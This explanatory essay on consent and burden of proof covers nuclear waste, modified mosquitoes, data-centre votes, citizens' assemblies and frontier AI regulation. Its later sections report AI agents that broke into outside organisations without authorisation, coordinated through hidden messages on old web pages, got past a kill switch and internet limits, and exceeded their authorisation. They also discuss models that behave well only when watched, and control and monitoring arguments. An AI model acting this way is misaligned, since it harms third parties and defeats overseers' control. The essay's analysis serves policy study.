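The right to refuse probably does not explain the whole difference from Yucca Mountain. Eurajoki and Östhammar already had nuclear power stations, so many residents worked in the industry and knew it well. Nevada had no commercial reactors but had a long history of nuclear weapons tests. Officials in Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, wanted the repository and the jobs it would bring, so a right to refuse might have led to opposite results depending on whether the county or the state held it.

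Canada had a similar problem deciding who counted as local. Eagle Lake First Nation, which says the site is also on its territory, went to court because the waste organisation had not accepted it as a host. Giving every group with a claim a veto would protect each of them more, but it would also let any one of them stop the project.

People who will live near these repositories thousands of years from now cannot vote on them, and a town council can only guess what they would want. Leaving the fuel in surface stores would also put future people at risk, and somebody would have to keep guarding it.

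### Paying for agreement

SKB promised investments of up to 2 billion kronor to its two finalists, Östhammar and Oskarshamn. Three-quarters would go to the town it did not choose, because the chosen town would get the jobs. This gave neither town much reason to accept the waste for the money alone. Ignace, a Canadian town of about 1,200 people, expects roughly C$170 million over 80 years.

Offers of money can also put people off. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in a part of Switzerland that might host nuclear waste whether they would accept it, and 51 per cent said yes. When the researchers added an offer of several thousand dollars a year for each resident, support fell to 25 per cent. Some people who had been willing to accept the waste as a duty evidently disliked being paid for it.

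A poor community may find it harder to refuse. In 1997 leaders of the Skull Valley Band of Goshutes, a tribe of about 120 people in Utah, agreed to let a group of utilities store spent nuclear fuel on their reservation. There were already a chemical weapons depot and other hazardous sites nearby, and the tribe had few other ways to earn money. The state and some members of the tribe opposed the deal. The federal government blocked it in 2006, and the utilities later gave up.

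Outsiders who protect a poor community from such an offer may leave it as poor as before. The community's agreement would mean more if it had a decent alternative.

### Mosquitoes in Florida and Burkina Faso

In November 2016, voters in the Florida Keys voted on a trial of mosquitoes that the company Oxitec had genetically modified so that most of their offspring would die. People were anxious about Zika and dengue, which the wild insects can spread. In August, the Food and Drug Administration had announced that the trial would have no significant effect on the environment. Oxitec planned to release the mosquitoes in Key Haven, a small suburb of Key West. About 65 per cent of voters there opposed the trial, while 58 per cent in the surrounding county supported it.

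Both votes were advisory. The mosquito control board decided to look for a site outside Key Haven, as most voters there wanted. Oxitec later developed a different strain of mosquito, and the board approved it in 2020 without another referendum. The company began releasing those mosquitoes in other parts of the Keys in 2021.

Burkina Faso's government halted a modified-mosquito project that a village had reportedly accepted. On 11 August 2025 the research project, Target Malaria, released about 16,000 modified male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan. Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*, reports that scientists had engineered them to have almost only male offspring. Target Malaria (2025) had approval from two national agencies and an ethics committee, and says that the villages also agreed. It did not explain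 in its announcement how it had asked them or whether anyone refused.

A week later the authorities told the team to stop, and on 22 August the research ministry ended the whole project. Officials sealed the facilities and said they would destroy the remaining mosquitoes, according to APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (2025). A coalition of civil society groups had criticised the release, and The North Africa Post's *Burkina Faso grounds Gates-backed mosquito project amid sovereignty, ethics row* (2025) reports that critics complained of a lack of transparency.

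The government was entitled to worry about more than one village. Target Malaria hopes to eventually use a gene drive, which makes an engineered gene spread quickly through a wild population. The mosquitoes it released in 2025 had no gene drive, but mosquitoes with one could cross into Mali or Ghana, whose people would also need a say. Still, the government had a poor claim to speak for the public, because army officers had seized power in 2022 and voters could not remove them.

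### Votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on the data centres where companies train and run AI models. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other trackers counted a few more measures but found the same lopsided result. Slade, Stockton and colleagues count 265,967 votes, 77 per cent of them for restrictions, in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*.

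The measures varied widely. Voters in Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio, banned data centres outright, with about three-quarters in favour. Many other towns set a limit of 25 megawatts, roughly the power that 20,000 American homes use, and some paused construction for 180 days. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that one Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, which only another public vote can reverse. Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, were the exception, rejecting a rule that would have required public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects.

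These voters were mostly worried about electricity, water, noise and land, and the votes do not show what they thought of AI models. In Sunbury, Ohio, more than 78 per cent of voters supported a ban that blocked a $2 billion Amazon project, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. The ban does not stop Amazon from building elsewhere or limit which chatbots people in Sunbury can use.

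The figure of 40 out of 41 also exaggerates national opposition, because towns that were happy to have a data centre had little reason to organise a vote. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens, not officials, started more than half the measures. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, campaigners needed 212 valid signatures and got 229.

Greater spending did not win these votes, though it may have done so in Cincinnati. A campaign group quoted by Mother Jones estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. But many votes may have come too late to stop particular projects, because state law often protects developers who already have approval. National Law Review adds that new limits may make existing data centres more valuable by reducing competition.

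The bans could also push construction towards places with less power to refuse. Mother Jones says companies are more likely to put data centres in communities of colour, and describes how Black-led groups in Memphis fought pollution from xAI's facility there. If well-organised towns keep voting no, someone needs to ensure that places like Memphis can too.

### Citizens' panels on AI

Some citizens' panels have considered AI itself. In 2019 two English juries, each with 18 members, spent five days discussing whether AI systems should have to explain their decisions. They generally preferred accuracy to explanations in medicine, but wanted explanations in hiring and criminal justice. In 2024 the Belgian government brought together 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to advise on European AI policy. Like the juries' conclusions, their recommendations were not binding.

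*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by the Yale political theorist Landemore, describes larger consultations run by AI companies. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas this model's answers were less biased than those of a model that followed the company's own principles. Meta held discussions about generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. These companies asked how their products should behave and chose whether to follow the advice. In January 2026 Anthropic published new principles for its model Claude that a small internal team had written with help from outside experts and the model itself.

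Austin (2026) complains in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a few executives and officials are making the important decisions in private. Landemore wants a much wider public to make such decisions. In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) that a global citizens' assembly could slow the development of frontier AI. Its members would represent humanity's diversity, and it would be independent of AI companies and national governments.

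Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, yet a hunter who expects the others to leave will chase a hare. The stag is a slower, safer pace of development, and the hare is the temporary lead that a company or country gets by racing. They argue that to slow down together, rivals need a way to verify what the others are doing and a witness that all of them trust, but not a world government.

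Suppose a country values a joint slowdown at 3, racing at 2 whatever its rival does, and being the only one to slow down at 0. It should slow down only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will too. Better verification could give it that confidence. But if racing while its rival slows down is worth 4, the country always does better by racing, and reassurance won't change that. The proposal therefore depends on Washington and Beijing preferring a shared slowdown to winning, which neither has clearly shown.

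### Competence, authority and enforcement

An assembly would also have to understand what it was deciding. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that ordinary citizens are well suited to judging how much risk a society should accept and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions behaved properly. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical failure or responding to an emergency, which requires speed and expertise, but they could set limits in advance on what officials may do in one.

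This is a sensible division, and the Cambridge board's work supports it. But setting the pace of AI involves both kinds of question. An assembly could decide that a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe is too high, but it would still need experts to estimate the risk, and many of the best-informed experts work for the AI companies.

An assembly's authority is harder to establish. Even a perfectly random sample of the world cannot consent on behalf of everyone else, and most people would never have heard of its members. In a small trial in 2021, a Global Assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery presented a declaration to the United Nations climate talks in Glasgow, and governments were free to ignore it. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a successor that would also begin with climate.

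National assemblies have had more influence when a government promised to act on their advice. Ireland's citizens' assembly recommended changing the country's abortion law, and voters approved the change in a binding referendum in 2018. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a citizens' climate convention's proposals "without filter", but then rejected or weakened several. A global assembly would have no parliament or electorate to adopt its proposals.

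Some critics don't want an international body to have such power at all. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* attacks a separate proposal, a letter in which AI company employees asked the United States to support an international slowdown. It argues that inspectors could not check what Chinese companies were doing, so only American companies would slow down. It also predicts that the employees who signed the letter would end up running any such committee. Choosing members by lottery would largely address the second objection, but verification would remain a serious problem.

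The Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) argues that distrust between the United States and China makes internationally verified standards more necessary. It adds that most African countries use frontier models without building them, yet may suffer much of the fraud, cyberattacks and lost work.

Landemore's earlier plan for a worldwide consultation addressed enforcement more directly. AI companies would first question people through their chatbots, and participants in slower discussions and citizens' assemblies would then revise the results. She compares the final document to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which can embarrass governments that violate it. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or chip supplies, though the countries that make the chips and the models are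 the most able to refuse.

A national body would have more leverage. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 Americans who would train for three months, serve for two years and choose three sets of principles for AI models. The U.S. government could then enforce those principles through its contracts. That would affect companies that want to sell to it, but it would not give a Kenyan or an Austrian any way to refuse.

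## What AI developers must show before release

Until a citizens' council or assembly has real power over AI, each developer decides when to release a frontier model, within the limits set by law. In early December 2026 those limits still varied widely between countries. The four questions about the laundry detergent help compare them: who must produce the evidence, how strong it must be, what happens while it is missing, and who pays if harm follows.

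### Europe

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that leading models exceed. The developer must test the model, reduce any serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but developers of models already on sale then have until August 2027 to comply.

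Nobody has to approve an AI model before it goes on sale. Most large developers have signed a code of practice under which they give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks around the time of its release, but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. This process is much like registering a chemical under REACH.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself and make the developer restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Although the developer must produce evidence first, the Commission can require extra safeguards only after its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

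A revised directive on defective products makes software companies liable for injury, damaged property and lost data without proof of carelessness. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Victims must still show that a defect caused the harm, though a court can presume this if the technology makes it too hard to prove. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a business whose systems fail has to rely on national law.

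### The American states

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model by the time they release it. The state sets no test a model must pass. A company breaks the law if it misleads the public about these risks or ignores its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's yearly revenue.

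SB 813, another California measure, relies on private organisations to verify AI systems, and developers can choose whether to take part. Illinois's SB 315 will add audits, but not until 2028.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with duties similar to California's and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The version legislators passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, the part of the bill that came closest to setting a standard of proof.

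The federal government has tried to stop states from going further. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Two months later the White House told Utah's senators that a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable". The bill did not become law. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

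### Congress and the Sanders–Casar bill

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. In June 2026 Trump created a process for developers to share models with the government before release, but the process is voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House, would require audits and incident reports. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if this "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The government would still have the burden of proof, which would be heavy because it would have to show that the risk was imminent as well as catastrophic.

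The bill's original text would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Lori Trahan, who wrote the bill with Republican Jay Obernolte, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes as of the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Senate negotiators have a separate draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

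Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 23 September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) explains. This would put the burden of proof on developers and stop their work while the evidence was missing. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, whatever the evidence. The government could dissolve a company that broke the law, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

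The ban's scope would depend heavily on how superintelligence is defined. The criteria, as summarised by Crowell & Moring, include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation, and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. If any one of these were enough, the ban might cover models that companies already use. Six days after the bill appeared, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their own documents, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The White House's term for ordinary chatbots is now almost the same as the bill's term for what it would ban.

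Congress had not passed the bill by early December. It will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both houses, but they have several competing proposals, and Trump could veto whichever one they pass.

### Britain and China

Britain has no law specifically on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models with developers' voluntary cooperation. In November 2026, a House of Commons committee found that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee wants a regulator that can require independent checks, pause risky training and block a release.

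The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to ban superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, which defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage Britain's security because it can displace or evade human authorities (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the full definition). Because the definition depends on what a system could do to the state, officials would have to judge the danger of something nobody had yet built. The bill would also let the government restrict the "precursors" needed to build superintelligence.

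More than 70 MPs and peers supported Sobel's bill, but Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would consider only narrower measures. Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get much further because such bills rarely become law without government support.

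On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited a letter in which the AI Security Institute said of current safety techniques that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). A regulator following a strong precautionary principle would treat this as a reason to stop. Burnham instead asked companies to be transparent, offered them the institute's help with testing and called for an international agreement in 2027.

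China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the public generally has to assess its security and register it with the authorities first. The accompanying technical standard requires a system to refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should not answer. But the tests are mostly about forbidden content, including political content, so a chatbot can pass without anyone showing that it is safe in the sense Burnham meant. The 2023 rules also do not cover models that a company develops without offering them to the public.

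### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Outside China, AI companies mostly set the standard of proof for their own new models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. On 1 September 2026 the company announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers and limited the most powerful cyber tools to a small group of testers.

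That was consistent with the framework, which requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a threshold but does not by itself forbid release. OpenAI deserves some credit for announcing an unwelcome result. But OpenAI itself decided both that the model had crossed the threshold and that the safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic made a similar judgement in June 2026. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements may be right, since the threshold is for a more extreme ability. Outsiders would need access to the model and the test results to check.

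Companies can also change their rules. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is a stag hunt problem, in which each party is better off cooperating only if the others do. Anthropic has a point that stopping alone might only help a less careful rival, but its decision to stop now depends partly on how fast other companies are moving.

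In September 2026 OpenAI said that developers should have to make a safety case before they continue a frontier training run. This would shift the burden of proof to developers well before release. In a November essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws on testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). Both companies could make safety cases without waiting for a law. But a safety case works as a check only if someone outside the company can reject it, which is harder to arrange voluntarily.

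### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor to check them again, and an independent committee of the board to make sure problems get fixed. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

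The signatories met officials on 3 December to set some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have the board committees meet by then. The companies may therefore hire their auditors a month before they agree on the minimum standards. The auditors will check whether a company's controls work as intended, but weak controls can do that without making a model safe.

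The accord could still affect who is held liable. Arnold & Porter points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If a company promised to hire an auditor and never did, someone suing it for negligence could use the promise as evidence.

Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, headed by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that the force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the beginning of February 2027. According to Baker Botts, the force is also considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable.

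### Exposure before release

The events of summer 2026 tested all these rules, and most of the harm happened before the models were on sale. In July, OpenAI models still under test got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had also accessed four other services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Meta reported that one of its models had done the same to another company. None of the organisations had agreed to take part in a test.

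A law that requires evidence at release comes too late for these organisations. California's SB 53 covers some risks from internal use, and developers must send the state regular summaries of them. But it defines a reportable loss of control as one that causes death or injury, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not be reportable unless another part of the law covers it, such as the part on models that deceive their developers. The FRONTIER Act and the British committee's proposal would cover models before release, but neither is law.

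The organisations that the models reached also could not easily find out who was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic's incidents went back to April, but it did not disclose them until 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). As with the technologies Brooks described, nobody outside the developers had the job of looking for the harm.

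American law does not make clear who pays. Computer-crime law generally applies only if someone intended the unauthorised access, and a developer can argue that it did not. The organisations could instead sue for negligence, but they would have to show that the company's precautions were unreasonable in a field with few settled standards. Crowell & Moring describes two bills, one from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and the other from Trahan, that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers or operators.

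Investors have firmer protection than the public. Anthropic is preparing a public share sale, and its draft prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to an opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site. The Securities and Exchange Commission can delay the sale if the company does not disclose its risks properly, but no federal agency can delay the release of a model because the public has not been told enough about the danger.

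### Who decided to stop

AI companies have paused or delayed some of their work. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model called Muse over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

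OpenAI stopped again within a month of restarting its largest run. After an agent in training got past limits on its internet access on 20 September, OpenAI paused the remaining training and much of the use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It said it would resume training only when confident it had additional safeguards. At the end of the month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

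These decisions are good evidence that companies will sometimes give up time and revenue for safety, even when no law requires it. The clearest example is the model OpenAI shelved after a test revealed a problem. OpenAI knew the result before any regulator could have, so an agency without access to internal tests would probably not have acted sooner.

But each company chose when to stop, what to stop and when it was safe to start again. Neither Hugging Face nor the government had a say in whether OpenAI should resume its largest run on 28 August. The pauses also followed incidents that had publicly embarrassed the companies, so they are weaker evidence of what a company would do if it found a similar problem that nobody else knew about while a rival was about to release a better model.

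### Where the presumption still holds

British law and American federal law still presume, with few exceptions, that AI is safe until shown harmful. The European Union and some American states now require developers to produce evidence, but let them release their systems without first judging whether that evidence is good enough. China makes developers wait before releasing public chatbots, though mainly to protect a different kind of safety.

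| Jurisdiction | Who must produce evidence? | To what standard? | What happens while it is missing? | Who pays for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The developer | The developer's own criteria, which the Commission can challenge | The model can go on sale without approval, but the Commission can fine the developer or have the model withdrawn | The software's maker, for individuals' losses from a defect |
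| California, and New York from January 2027 | The developer | The developer's published framework | The model can go on sale, but the state can seek a penalty | Whoever is liable under ordinary law |
| United States, federal law | Nobody before release | None | The model can go on sale | Whoever is liable under ordinary law, mostly state law |
| Britain | Nobody before release | None | The model can go on sale | Whoever is liable under ordinary law |
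| China | The developer of a public chatbot | Official tests, mostly of content | The public service waits | Whoever is liable under ordinary law |

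## Should the burden be reversed for AI?

In most of the world, a company can release a frontier model before anyone outside the company has judged it safe. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Affirmative safety* for reversing this. They want regulators to list the disasters that advanced AI might cause and set a maximum probability for each. Developers would then have to show that they are keeping the risks below those limits, and a lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough.

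This proposal would change three of the four answers in the detergent example. The developer would produce the evidence, the regulator would set the standard, and the model would stay unreleased in the meantime. The proposal doesn't settle who pays if the model causes harm.

Wasil and colleagues suggest illustrative risk limits of one in 100,000 for biological weapons or loss of control, and one in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock. They do not specify whether the limits apply per model, per company or per year. If each model were allowed a one-in-100,000 risk, 50 releases could add up to a risk of about one in 2,000.

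### What developers know and admit

Under a presumption of safety, critics have to show that a model is dangerous, but the developer has the model, the training records and most of the test results. Developers also say the dangers are grave. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2023 interview in which Dario Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at about 10 to 25 per cent. Truthdig attributes to him the stronger claim that AI has a 25 per cent chance of killing everyone, and asks what would happen if the head of McDonald's said that about its burgers. The authorities would presumably close the restaurants until he showed the burgers were safe.

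Amodei's figure was a guess, and a company may gain from making its product sound powerful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also objects to treating AI as if it had a fixed chance of causing disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build it. This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants to ban AI, but it gives little support for presuming AI safe, because if so much depends on developers' care, somebody has to check how careful each developer is.

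Some mistakes might also be impossible to correct. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that humanity may get only one chance, because people who lost control of a hostile superintelligent system could not regain it. No court could compensate them either. This supports a stricter rule for a few extreme risks, but not for every chatbot error.

Druzin and colleagues also worry that AI will become part of power grids, communications and banking, and that nobody could then turn it off without enormous disruption. AI companies already depend heavily on their own products. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But developers replace their models every few months, so a regulator who withdrew one version could often leave users with the previous one.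 Withdrawal would not work for a model that people had already downloaded.

Reversing the burden of proof would not answer Truthdig's main complaint, which is that the companies never asked the people they endanger. A regulator could approve a model on excellent evidence and still not ask those people.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry were among the first signatories, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 71,000 people had signed by July 2026.

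Each condition is a veto, so the public could refuse superintelligence even if scientists agreed it would be safe. But the statement doesn't specify who would measure public support or in which countries, and results in the September 2026 polls varied with the wording of the questions.

The scientific condition is hard to meet because the ban covers development as well as sale, so scientists would have to agree that a superintelligent system was safe before anybody had built one to test. Physicists could use evidence from cosmic rays to show that a collider was safe before switching it on, but there is no comparable natural evidence about superintelligence. The signatories might reply that testing a system nobody can control could itself be the disaster. That is a good reason for the ban, but it also means the ban could last indefinitely.

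### Does international law require it?

Druzin and colleagues argue that governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI, even though scientists disagree about the risk. The precautionary principle has spread from environmental law to health and product safety, and they think experts' warnings about AI meet its test of a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Human rights treaties also require governments to protect life.

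A duty to regulate does not by itself reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues think a reversal would be logical because developers know the most about their products. One precedent they can cite is a 1992 treaty under which states that wanted to keep the option of dumping radioactive waste in the north-east Atlantic had to report studies showing that it would be harmless. But Druzin and colleagues concede that this reading of the precautionary principle "has not yet received sufficient international support". In 2010 the International Court of Justice held, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, that a precautionary approach to their river treaty did not reverse the burden of proof.

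Their argument is therefore more useful to a government that has chosen to regulate AI than to someone trying to force a government to demand proof of safety. No international court could easily compel the United States or China, where companies build most frontier models, to regulate AI or demand such proof.

### How a safety case would carry the burden

A developer could try to meet the burden of proof with a safety case, a method that six British industries already use. For example, a company might prepare one before releasing an AI agent that does office work over the internet. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) divide the work into six steps.

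1. The company describes everything it will deploy, including the model, the monitoring software and the staff who review suspicious activity, and where it will all operate.
2. It replaces the vague promise that the agent won't cause a catastrophe with specific outcomes to rule out, such as a copy of the model leaving its servers.
3. It justifies its assumptions, for example that thieves cannot steal the model.
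4. It divides the system into parts small enough to study, such as one agent and the software that watches it.
5. It shows that no part is likely to cause one of those outcomes by itself.
6. It shows that the parts are unlikely to cause one together.

The last step would be easy to neglect. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several agents worked together and left one another messages on defunct web pages and old wikis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. A company that had tested its agents only one at a time could have missed this coordination.

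A regulator or another outside body then decides whether to accept the safety case. Clymer and colleagues recommend that it also review a "risk case" against the model, so that somebody has the job of looking for harm. Auditors would keep checking after release and withdraw approval if new evidence undermined the safety case.

Developers can use four kinds of argument in the last two steps. An inability argument is that the model could not cause the disaster even without restrictions. To support it, testers devise tasks that a dangerous model could do, train the model to attempt them, and show that it still fails. A control argument is that the model might be capable of causing the disaster, but monitoring and restrictions prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could do great harm but reliably behaves as intended. A deference argument is that AI advisers at least as credible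 as human experts judge the model safe.

The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it lacks dangerous abilities, but developers lose this argument as their models improve. OpenAI can no longer say that GPT-6 Astra lacks dangerous hacking skills, because it rated those skills Critical. It has to rely mainly on controls, and events in summer 2026 showed that controls can fail. Tom's Hardware reports that in one case an OpenAI agent got past several safeguards, including a kill switch, and people had to stop it manually.

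Trustworthiness is much harder to establish, because a model may behave well only when it detects that it is being tested. Wasil and colleagues suggest first testing the methods researchers would use to check for this. The researchers would receive a set of models that all behave the same way when watched, some of which had been secretly trained to disobey when nobody is watching. They would have to identify the disobedient models by examining the models' internal workings. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues knew of no findings from such work that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

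Tests can also miss rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in every ten million uses, a trial of 100,000 uses has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. But if 900 million people each used the model once a week, the failure would happen about 90 times a week.

Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen possible safety arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would work for very powerful models. None got the top rating on all three. There is still no accepted method for proving a highly capable model safe, as the British AI Security Institute's warning of November 2026 suggests.

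Researchers haven't agreed on a standard of proof either. Clymer and colleagues give a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe as an example of an acceptable limit, a hundred times the limit Wasil and colleagues suggest for losing control of AI. The difference may be partly because Clymer and colleagues include smaller disasters in their definition of catastrophe. But Joshua Clymer and David Krueger worked on both papers, so even people who favour safety cases may need a regulator to set the limit.

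### A ban under another name?

If no developer can make a convincing safety case, a law that requires one would stop frontier AI. To show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 attempts, a developer would need about 300,000 attempts without a failure. Those attempts would all have to be similar to real use, and nobody can run even one realistic test of an AI takeover.

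This is a serious objection to any proposal that treats proof of safety as a routine requirement. Some supporters would accept the consequence, because they think nobody should build a machine that might kill everyone until someone can show that it won't. A ban would at least make that consequence explicit. Representative Greg Casar again called for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control" in response to Amodei's November essay, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports.

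The objection is weaker for models only slightly more capable than those already in use, since inability and control arguments may be enough for some dangers. But a record of harmless releases would not be enough by itself. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger that the fact that a fault had not caused a catastrophe before was "no guarantee" unless engineers completely understood it.

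### Delay, rivals and incumbents

Adam Thierer, who made the case for permissionless innovation, has applied it to AI at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In 2024 he proposed that Congress set a "learning period" during which governments would hold off on making new AI rules. He prefers to use existing law to address actual harms from specific uses of AI. That works for a biased hiring program, but it would leave little chance to learn if the first serious harm were a global catastrophe.

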